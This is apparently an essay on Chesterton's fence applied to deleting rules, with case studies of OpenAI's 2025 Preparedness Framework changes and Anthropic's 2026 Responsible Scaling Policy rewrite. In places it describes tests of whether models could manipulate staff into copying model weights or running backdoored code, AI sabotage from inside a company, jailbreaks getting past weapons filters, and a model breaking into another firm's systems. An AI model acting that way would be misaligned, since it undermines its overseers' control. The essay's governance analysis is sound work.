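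Suppose the laboratory's head of security opposes going from two signatures to one. The engineer can ask whether three would be better. If the head of security thinks so, they disagree about how much checking the laboratory needs, and there is no sign of status quo bias. If the head of security thinks three would waste time, the engineer can ask why two is the right number.

There may be a good reason to require two signatures rather than one or three. A second signature stops a dishonest employee from acting alone, while a third helps only against two employees acting together, which is presumably rarer. This gives the rule a rationale, though perhaps not the drafters', and the laboratory can check it. For example, if one employee can already connect a computer by plugging in a phone, the second signature does not provide the protection the head of security thinks it does.

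The number of signatures does not suit the test well, because Bostrom and Ord designed it for continuous quantities and it gives clearer results for small changes. Going from two signatures to one is a large change. Staff time is a better fit. The signatories have spent 75 hours on requests. Nobody chose that total, and it would be strange if both 70 and 80 hours would have been worse.

Bostrom and Ord accept that a defender of the status quo can sometimes meet the challenge. The transition may do more harm than the change does good, for example if other safeguards at the laboratory rely on the second signature. A change may also be imprudent if it offers small gains but risks very large losses. This second reply is serious if the rule might prevent a disaster, but it may also commit the head of security to a third signature, since a danger grave enough to rule out relying on one might justify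 requiring three. Bostrom and Ord add that uncertainty alone does not favour the status quo, because a change can also turn out better than expected.

They also propose a double reversal test, which takes these costs and risks into account. Suppose the supplier of the laboratory's test computers starts to require its own approval for each internet connection, and the laboratory drops its second signature to keep the total amount of checking the same. Two years later, the supplier stops requiring approval. If restoring the second signature would then be worthwhile, the rule passes. If not, there is a strong initial case for dropping the signature today. The head of security has to judge whether restoring it would be worthwhile, not predict whether anyone would bother, since staff may fail to restore a useful rule out of the same inertia that leads them to keep a useless one.

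The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked one way to meet their burden of proof, and that their test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought. The test is particularly weak when a rule's rationale is lost, because people comparing one, two and three signatures can weigh only the consequences they know about. If the drafters were worried about something that no one at the laboratory has thought of, people making the comparison will leave it out whether they are considering more signatures or fewer.

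### Deleting first and restoring what proves necessary

Deleting a rule and seeing what happens can uncover purposes that nobody thought of. Elon Musk made this a routine at his companies. Confino (2023), in *During 'the most concentrated pain' in his life, Elon Musk saved Tesla*, traces the practice to 2017 and 2018, when Tesla was struggling to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week. The first two steps of "the algorithm", as Musk called it, are to question every requirement and delete any part of the process that can go. Engineers should simplify, speed up and automate what is left only after that.

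Each requirement has to come with the name of the person who made it. In a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk that Farnam Street quotes, Musk says engineers should never accept "the safety department" as the source of a requirement. In Everyday Astronaut's *Starbase Tour and Interview with Elon Musk* (2021), he explained that an engineer can ask a person, but not a department, why a requirement exists. Chesterton would probably have approved of this step. If the laboratory had put a name beside the two-signature rule, the engineer could have started the search by calling that person.

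The second step departs from Chesterton. Musk tells engineers that if they don't later have to restore at least 10% of what they removed, they haven't deleted enough. Whatever went wrong without a requirement shows what it was doing, so the engineer can record the missing reason when restoring it.

The practice depends on engineers noticing a mistaken deletion and on the company being able to tolerate the failure that reveals it. Musk told Everyday Astronaut that SpaceX can tolerate failures in its Starship rocket but not in its Dragon capsule, so it designs them in opposite ways. Starship was flying with nobody on board, "so we can blow things up". Dragon carries astronauts, so SpaceX tests it exhaustively and builds in large margins.

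Musk also recommends removing tests from the middle of a production line once engineers have diagnosed the problems and a high share of products pass at the end. That makes sense if someone still checks the finished product. Similarly, the laboratory could drop the second signature if it had monitoring that reliably caught dangerous connections and shut them down in time. Without such monitoring, it might not learn that dropping the signature was a mistake until the harm was done.

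Tesla employees had to question requirements that included safety regulations, according to Confino. The company later made record numbers of Model 3s, but its injury rate was 30% above that of the rest of the car industry, according to Isaacson's biography. Long hours and the pace of work could explain the difference, so the figure does not show that deleting requirements hurt anyone. But an injury is harder to trace to a missing requirement than a stopped production line is, so engineers could easily fail to restore a rule that had prevented some injuries.

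Suppose the laboratory deletes 20 unexplained requirements and later restores two. If each of the other 18 cost $20,000 a year, and each mistake costs $50,000 to discover and fix, the laboratory is $260,000 better off after a year. But suppose one of the two mistaken deletions also carried a 1% chance of a $100 million disaster before anyone noticed the mistake. That adds an expected loss of $1 million, so the deletions lose money on average, even though 99 out of 100 laboratories that tried this would avoid the disaster and conclude that it had saved them money.

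## What OpenAI dropped from its safety framework, and what reasons it gave

When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it dropped or narrowed several safety provisions. Both versions are public, so outsiders can check what a provision was for and whether OpenAI gave a reason for changing it. The original purposes are often easy to find, because *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) often states them close to the requirements themselves.

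Two of the changes drew particular criticism. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic danger and publicly explained why. It also narrowed a requirement to test fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular use), but did not explain that change.

### Persuasion

In 2023, OpenAI tracked four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. It planned to rate each model low, medium, high or critical on all four, with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if every rating with safeguards was medium or below.

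OpenAI gave a rationale for each rating level. For persuasion, one worry was that a model could produce, at almost no cost, very persuasive content that usually takes people a lot of work. A model rated high would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A model rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, and OpenAI called such a model "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

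The category covered models that could help somebody swing an election, but it also had the less obvious purpose of covering models that manipulate the people guarding them. OpenAI put its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) there. Its sample tests included whether a model could persuade OpenAI's own employees to enter their passwords on a fake login page, run code with a hidden backdoor, or copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new location.

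OpenAI even used persuasion in a worked example of how the framework would operate. In the example, a newly trained model is rated high risk for persuasion. OpenAI doesn't release the model until safeguards bring the rating down to medium. Meanwhile, it protects the model from thieves, who would probably include foreign disinformation groups.

Senior staff publicly took the danger of AI persuasion seriously. Mądry (2023) told a US Senate forum in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* that "individualized persuasion" was one of the company's four priority areas of catastrophic risk. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in a post quoted in The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence.

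The 2025 version introduced five criteria for tracking a danger. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (nobody could do the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria. It also left persuasion out of its new research categories, which cover dangers that need more study before OpenAI tracks them.

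Another reason OpenAI gave was that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and it pointed to its work on industry standards and state laws for showing where a piece of content came from. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

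OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. It may have been severity, since the company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a manipulated election need not cause either. Zvi Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought the only possible technical ground for dropping persuasion was that its harm was not instantaneous and could be remedied, but objected that people may be unable to undo the effects because they have been persuaded not to. A model at the old critical level could presumably also convince people that it was not at that level.

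Other critics spoke to Fortune for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend in which companies stop prioritizing a risk just as their systems get close to posing it.

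Some people defended the decision to drop persuasion. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than weapons or cyberattacks, so handling it through the terms of service seemed reasonable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed comparison of the two versions that is mostly harsh on the company, also supports dropping persuasion. It expresses not much concern about models changing people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus, but some concern about manipulation and deception.

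Enforcing terms of service works best for political content. If a campaign uses ChatGPT to mass-produce propaganda, OpenAI can detect the account and close it. But terms of service offer no protection against a disinformation group that has stolen the model, or against a model that persuades an employee to copy its weights. OpenAI considered both cases in 2023 but mentioned neither when it explained the change.

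Parts of the old persuasion category survive elsewhere in the 2025 text. One of the new research categories covers models that undermine their safeguards, for example by deceiving people, and another covers long autonomous operations, including social engineering where an attack needs it. Someone may therefore have reviewed what the persuasion category did and moved some of it to these new categories. But OpenAI tests for tracked dangers with each major release, while for research categories it promises only to develop better tests and a better understanding of the threat. It also did not tell readers that these concerns used to fall under persuasion.

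Goldman and Kahn reported no reply from OpenAI to its critics. The closest thing to a reply was the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to comply with new laws. It covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI says that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release. It calls its approach exploratory and sets no risk levels for manipulation, though it sets them for the other dangers in the document.

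This is a better answer to the 2023 provision than the one OpenAI gave in 2025, because it explains why testing a model before release might be the wrong way to catch persuasion. The anonymous researcher had argued roughly the same thing a year earlier. OpenAI's 2025 answer was that persuasion fails a new set of criteria, which leaves open whether those criteria are right.

### Tests on fine-tuned models

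The 2023 framework required OpenAI to test for dangerous abilities in ordinary models and also in "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. OpenAI said that fine-tuning may bring out abilities a model does not otherwise show, and that it wanted to test the worst case it knew of. For example, before checking whether a model could help make a biological weapon, testers might first give it extra training in the relevant biology. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a reader's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise says that OpenAI would fine-tune models for dangerous capabilities and then test them.

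The results mattered for security as well as for release. OpenAI used a model's rating without safeguards to decide how well to protect it, and a high rating called for hardened defences against theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights can fine-tune it however they like, so it makes sense to base the defences on what a thief could do with the model, though OpenAI did not spell out this conclusion in 2023.

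In the 2025 version, OpenAI aims to find out what a likely attacker could get a model to do. Its testers use the strongest settings, the best supporting software, and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds. The testing should match the access attackers are expected to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". In a footnote, OpenAI says that if it fine-tunes a model already found to be below the High threshold, the new version will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly.

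One sensible argument for this change is that a test on a fine-tuned version overstates what outsiders can do with a model if they can use it only through OpenAI's own service and cannot fine-tune it. If OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune the model, the framework may require a new assessment. Another argument is that fine-tuning a model separately for each danger takes time. OpenAI said elsewhere in the document that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, but it did not give that as a reason for this change.

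The weak point is protection against theft. OpenAI still requires strong security once a model reaches the High threshold, but it may now decide whether a model has reached that threshold without fine-tuning it first. A model that would cross the threshold only after fine-tuning could therefore get too little security, and a thief could fine-tune it. OpenAI reduces this problem somewhat by treating any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also gives released weights only as an example of when it would fine-tune, so it could choose to do so in other cases.

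Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed the change soon after the new version came out and wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Adler also pointed out that the company had left this reduction off its list of changes. But Goldman and Kahn also quote Adler as "overall happy" that OpenAI had updated the framework, which had probably taken a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required".

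Adler was right that the changelog does not mention the change, and the announcement does not mention it either. The closest entry in the changelog is about "elicitation", the work of drawing out a model's abilities. In it, OpenAI says that it is providing more detail on its approach and will consider a range of techniques. Someone who read only that entry could easily conclude that testing had become more thorough. Mowshowitz separately warned readers not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete, but OpenAI had introduced the list as "key changes" and did not claim to have included everything.

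Fortune and Obsolete, a publication about the AI industry, both covered Adler's criticism, and neither reported a reply from OpenAI on this point.

The narrowing may have changed little in practice. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had ignored the part of the 2023 requirement that concerned fine-tuned models. If so, the 2025 text brought the promise closer to what staff were already doing. That would be a respectable reason to revise the text, though an embarrassing one to publish. It would not show whether the tests were worth running, because there would be no results to judge them by.

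### Other removals

OpenAI did explain some other removals in the changelog, and one explanation is close to what Chesterton asked for, because OpenAI knew what the test it removed was for and said that it did not do the job. In 2023, the company planned to check its safeguards by repeating its tests for dangerous abilities with the safeguards switched on. In 2025, it called this a "flawed approach" and replaced it with separate assessments of how well each safeguard works. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that safeguards usually work when a tester simply asks a dangerous question, but users can get around them with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat them.

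OpenAI's explanation for giving safety drills lower priority is weaker. In 2023, it wanted at least one drill a year to build the organisation's "muscle memory" for emergencies, including for resisting the pressures of its own business and culture. In 2025, it prioritised constantly attacking and assessing its own safeguards over drills. These tests show whether the safeguards hold, but not whether managers would make good decisions in a crisis. OpenAI may have decided that practising such decisions was not worth the time, but it did not say so.

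OpenAI also removed the "unknown unknowns" provision without listing the change in the changelog. Under that heading, the 2023 framework said staff would keep looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified. Mowshowitz wanted to keep it, arguing that waiting until a danger is known and then revising the framework defeats the purpose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues instead that the heading never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it anyway.

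### Whether the drafters knew the original reasons

The people who dropped persuasion almost certainly knew why OpenAI had tracked it. The rationale was in the document they were replacing, and Altman, who had publicly predicted superhuman persuasion, still ran the company. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a spokesperson said that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had taken over the Preparedness team from Mądry in July 2024, was closely involved in preparing the new version. He had presumably read the old one. OpenAI did not explain why the original concern, about a weapon for controlling nation-states, no longer called for testing before release.

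The evidence on the fine-tuning requirement is less direct. The 2025 text keeps fine-tuning for models whose weights OpenAI releases, which are the ones outsiders can most freely fine-tune. This suggests that the drafters understood the purpose of the test and narrowed it deliberately. But they could have written the same words without looking up the 2023 rationale. OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for tracking dangers and that some of its new reports resembled Anthropic's. So the drafters were reading other companies' policies, and could have picked up a general idea about released weights from the wider field.

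When a company deletes a rule without explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether it has forgotten why it made the rule or remembers but finds the explanation awkward or not worth the space. Adler's criticism shows that OpenAI failed to announce a change, but not that anyone there had forgotten what the tests were for.

OpenAI's internal records might settle the matter. Under the 2023 procedure, any team that wanted to change the framework had to submit the proposed new text with a summary of the evidence supporting the change "and evidence against". If staff followed this procedure in 2025, OpenAI should have a document summarizing the evidence for and against the fine-tuning change.

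The 2025 version drops that requirement, so people proposing a change no longer have to set out the evidence against it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group now reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI still undertakes to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Of the provisions OpenAI removed, the dropped requirement was the most relevant to preserving rationales. OpenAI has not explained the removal, and in the changelog entry on governance it says only that it has clarified the process.

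Other staff may not have known the rules, even if the drafters knew the reasons for them. A former employee wrote to Obsolete that details about safety procedures had been "very siloed" inside OpenAI, and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised". Nor could the person tell whether the company had kept its promises, or who was working on them. This is one anonymous account, and Obsolete does not give the person's role. It also concerns what the provisions were, not why they existed. But if it is typical, few employees could have noticed that a provision had gone, let alone defended it.

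Staff turnover probably made this harder. Candela left the Preparedness role a few weeks before the new version came out and became what he called an intern on a healthcare team. The spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had by then spread its preparedness work across several teams and put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group. The group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at the company for five years but had led the group for only two months. Its members serve one-year terms, which OpenAI says it can renew to retain knowledge and experience.

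### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI is now revising the framework again. On 18 August 2026, after one of its models had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. The new version is meant to bring together monitoring, alignment work and security across training and deployment, and to better reflect what future models can do and where they operate.

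OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. On 1 September, it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity under the April 2025 framework, in which it had said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level. Later that month, in its guidelines on safety cases, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training. In November, it published an account of how it manages risk from training to deployment, but this did not replace the framework.

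It is too early to say whether the rewrite will restore, replace or finally drop the provisions on persuasion and fine-tuned models, since the August announcement mentions neither. The announcement focuses on what models might do while OpenAI is still training and testing them. OpenAI has good reason to start there, because one of its models recently broke into another firm's systems. For now, the Preparedness Framework does not cover persuasion, and the document OpenAI wrote for regulators covers it only in a limited way, as harmful manipulation.

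That document also contains a partial substitute for testing fine-tuned models. OpenAI says it adds "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a risk, and that it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. A large enough margin could cover the extra ability that fine-tuning would bring out. But OpenAI does not say how large its margins are, and it would have trouble knowing how large they need to be without fine-tuning some models.

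The people drafting the next version may also have less help from colleagues who remember the earlier ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. The drafters will probably start from the 2025 text, which calls for fine-tuning a model before testing it if the model's weights will be released. They would have to read the 2023 version to find out why OpenAI once meant to do this more widely.

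## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, led by a designer of the original idea

Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026, whereas outsiders had to guess why OpenAI narrowed its tests on fine-tuned models. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's revision, gave a much longer personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, so he was unusually well placed to explain what the promise was for.

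### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. When a model crossed a capability threshold, the company had to have the next level of safeguards in place. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would apparently have to pause, whatever its competitors did.

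Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still has a table of thresholds and matching safeguards, but the strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It separately lists what it plans to do regardless of other companies, and these plans can fall well short of the recommendations. For a model that can greatly speed up AI research, the policy recommends that the developer show that neither a leading state's hackers nor the developer's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for such a model consists of security research projects, central logs, tests of its models and safeguards, and published findings.

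Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

In its announcement, Anthropic added that the thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly. A single company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels, because RAND, a research organisation, considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

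A limited promise to delay remains in an appendix. Anthropic will delay development if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and it can't yet make a strong case that the model is safe. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not matched. Both conditions depend on information about other companies, which Anthropic says it will often lack.

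The new version also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it grades itself on, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports assess the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff can use. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. GovAI thought that the Roadmap and Risk Reports would make the company more transparent, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

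### Karnofsky's account of the old policy

Karnofsky worked out the original idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He hoped that a company that had publicly called a model unsafe without certain safeguards would work hard to build them, if only to avoid embarrassment. He also expected governments to find it easier to require practices that developers had already adopted, and he wanted more agreement about how dangerous AI was becoming. Karnofsky says a substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal. METR's original description included an escape clause, under which a company could sometimes keep building unsafe models because reckless rivals were doing so, as long as it was open about this with its staff, its board and the authorities.

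Karnofsky's best evidence that the policy worked concerns jailbreaks. The ASL-3 deployment standard required Anthropic to make it hard to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers gave priority to filters on users' questions and the models' answers largely because the policy called for them. Other staff then had to build the filters into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap, deal with customers the filters wrongly blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and get partner companies to run the same filters. Most of these people were busy with other things, and he thinks that without a written company goal only some of them would have worked on the problem, which would have left the protection weak.

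He is "pretty uncertain" whether the result justified the effort. But if he is right about the cause, the requirement led to something that would not otherwise have happened. An employee who knew only about the customer complaints could easily have thought the requirement was unnecessary.

Karnofsky also describes a useful side effect of Anthropic's 2025 report explaining how it met the ASL-3 standard. When staff later considered changing the filters or granting exemptions, somebody often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He liked that this discouraged risk-increasing changes without forbidding them.

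The higher safety levels worked much less well. Most people read the old policy as requiring Anthropic to protect its models' weights from state-backed hackers once the models crossed the next thresholds. Its leaders thought the models could well cross them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the weights in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or limiting the use of the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste their time, or improve security gradually and hope the models stayed below the thresholds.

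This also put pressure on the people assessing the models. If they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company and, Karnofsky thought, would do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable decisions, so his account is evidence only that the pressure existed, and outsiders cannot check how strong it was.

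The same objection applies to any threshold that triggers a burdensome consequence, because a company measuring itself has a reason to find a low result. It can reduce that temptation by softening the consequence or by having someone else do the measuring. Version 3.0 mostly softens the consequence. Karnofsky says that Anthropic was cautious about compulsory outside review because it had almost no experience with it and could do little about a reviewer who was unreasonable but credible. Reviewers without conflicts of interest were also hard to find, since many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and might donate to them. He would have liked the review requirement to start at a somewhat lower level of AI capability, and attributes the high bar partly to lack of time.

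Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He runs a faster five kilometres, he says, when he aims for his personal record than when he aims for the world record. The old goals came from asking what would make the risk low, and he had assumed in 2023 that companies would object to anything they could not do. For the new Roadmap, Anthropic asked the people who would do the work whether it was feasible. Goals chosen this way may get more done but still fall well short of what safety requires. Karnofsky accepts this, and says neither version of the policy could keep risks low on a voluntary basis.

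### Two readings of the ASL-3 security standard

ASL-3 also included a security standard, and Karnofsky reports that people disagreed about its purpose. Some believed Anthropic wanted to stop even its own skilled technical employees with authorised access to model weights from stealing them. Others believed the company had a lower goal, which did not require stopping sophisticated insiders. He considers the first goal unrealistic in the time available and thinks Anthropic probably meets the second.

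The disagreement affected how necessary particular safeguards seemed. Much of the security work went into limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. Model weights are very large files, so these limits would slow a thief down and give staff a better chance of noticing the theft. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably meet the lower standard even without them. An editor who wanted to remove the limits could therefore hear from one colleague that they exceeded the standard and from another that they were essential, even if both colleagues had worked there since the standard was introduced.

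The written record explains some of the confusion. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3 security that included an insider-threat programme and a requirement that another employee approve access to model weights. The policy then explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so a reader could reasonably assume the standard was meant to stop a clever employee acting alone. In May 2025, the same month it put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders.

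Anthropic explained the amendment by saying that, at this level of ability, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using unguarded models to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any question, than through theft, which few employees could carry out anyway. It also worried that AI systems might sabotage the company's work from inside, which does not depend on anyone stealing the weights. Because Anthropic stated what harm the standard was supposed to prevent, a later editor can check its explanation. However, Anthropic narrowed the requirement just as it came into force, so the company has an obvious interest in finding that the narrower version was enough.

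Karnofsky does not say how many people held each view, or whether they still disagreed after the amendment. Still, such direct evidence from inside a developer is rare. The standard's purpose became unclear without anyone having to leave or forget anything. People can agree on the wording of a safety provision while expecting different things from it, whereas Chesterton imagined a fence with one reason behind it. When people's expectations differ in this way, a drafter who is asked what the provision was for will give a sincere answer that another drafter would dispute.

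### The critics and Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky's essay drew long replies on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. In the most detailed, a commenter said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the RSP would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise, and had presented it as the explicit commitment outsiders could hold Anthropic to. The commenter accepted that the policy had always allowed revisions, but said that people who predicted this one were often dismissed or insulted, and called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise".

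The commenter pointed to an old exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had insisted that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that he had been describing what the text required, and had not said that the text would never change. He had also always said that the plan depended on governments turning such policies into law. The commenter compared this to a website that assures its users it will never share their private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them all. The comparison is fair to Anthropic's employees, if the commenter reports them accurately, but less fair to Karnofsky, whom the same commenter found clear and consistent over the years.

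A second complaint was about security. The commenter had long argued that no company could protect its models from state hackers without drastic measures, and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it, as it then did. Some people had dismissed the danger of China stealing advanced models because Anthropic had promised to prevent it. It is unclear how many people relied on that promise, since another commenter, who had often discussed AI security with funders and policy researchers, had never heard anyone cite the RSP in those discussions.

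Commenters also disputed the policy's main success. The first critic believed that anyone could jailbreak almost any model in about ten hours. Others replied that the critic's example involved a chemical weapon, which the filters did not cover at the time. A researcher involved in that work said that getting past the filters for biological weapons later took about 40 hours, and that the weakness had since been patched. These figures suggest that the filters slow attackers down but don't stop determined ones. Karnofsky's claim depends on how weak the protection would have been without the requirement, which the figures don't show.

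Karnofsky had answered several likely objections in the essay. One was that dropping the promise would encourage other companies to lower their standards. He replied that abandoning it at the last moment would look much worse. He rejected keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use the escape clause, because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow. He also doubted that a one-sided pause would alert the world to the danger. He expected that, in the political environment of early 2026, it would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money and recruit.

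When asked what a commitment is worth if the company can revise it at any time, Karnofsky pointed out that this revision had taken a year of hard work. He wants revising the policy to remain somewhat difficult, but thinks people should judge each change on its merits without presuming that loosening a rule is bad. He added that he would have proposed a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat it as fixed.

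He does think a one-sided pause could be right in some future circumstances, and has written a private document about what those circumstances might be. The critic asked him to publish it. Publishing it would help outsiders, who know that Anthropic no longer promises to pause at the old thresholds but don't know what might persuade it to pause now.

### Whether the rewrite passes Chesterton's test

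Karnofsky plainly satisfies the duty to inquire, because he can say what the old commitments were supposed to do, where they worked and where they did harm. He could also proceed under the veto reading, since he knows their purpose.

Karnofsky helped design the general idea but did not write Anthropic's first policy. He began advising the company about a year after it adopted the RSP and joined full-time in January 2025. His account of what changed differs from Anthropic's. The company named an anti-regulatory political climate as one of three causes of the problem, while Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation were already known and that he was mainly correcting design flaws. In a footnote, he attributes the differing accounts of the revision to different understandings of what the original was for, and he believes that both accounts are honest.

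One commenter guessed that Karnofsky never thought Anthropic should pause alone, but thought the policy should say it would because that would push staff to build safeguards. If so, the policy contained a promise that at least one designer of the idea did not expect a company to keep, and people who knew only the text could not have worked out the promise's purpose.

By 2026, outsiders were also using the promise to judge whether Anthropic was trustworthy, and a few had apparently built their own plans on it. Karnofsky noticed this use, which a designer could easily overlook because he remembers wanting something else. He writes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". After considering this use of the rule, he decided it was not worth preserving.

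Passing the test rules out removing a rule through ignorance of what it does. Karnofsky could still be wrong about whether competitors would have joined a pause, or whether staff will work as hard on goals if missing them would not trigger one. He calls the second question "very much an open question". He also works for the company, which the change frees from an expensive obligation. An outsider might have judged these questions more impartially, but would have known much less about them.

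GovAI cautiously sided with him. It thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments on paper that the company would not follow in practice, but it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That position is sensible if Anthropic would have broken the promise, which nobody can now find out.

### Later versions and the research threshold

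Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Within weeks of the rewrite, readers noticed that one of its thresholds was ambiguous. A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" could mean either one that doubled the pace at which AI improves or one that only doubled researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic said that it meant the pace of improvement. It also clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, even if the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised a threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

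Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, was still the latest version the company listed on 2 December. It retains both the industry-wide recommendations and the appendix about competitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also covers changes to the policy, so readers can find them without comparing versions line by line.

The new Roadmap has had some early success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, the company met its goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. This fits Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get results, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it. Anthropic had earlier met an easier goal, launching some ambitious security research projects, which it then replaced with more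 detailed goals.

Karnofsky also predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about its models once an unwelcome finding had less drastic consequences. The evidence is mixed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But even with the milder consequences, METR was readier than Anthropic to see a threshold as crossed. It thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

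Five days after that review, Anthropic said in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Declaring the threshold met based on a forecast is the sort of candour Karnofsky had hoped for. However, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gives a company strong legal reasons to disclose risks early. As Karnofsky understood the old policy, crossing a very similar threshold without much stronger safeguards would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down.

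### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the time to improve its security and the alignment of its models. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He said it would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

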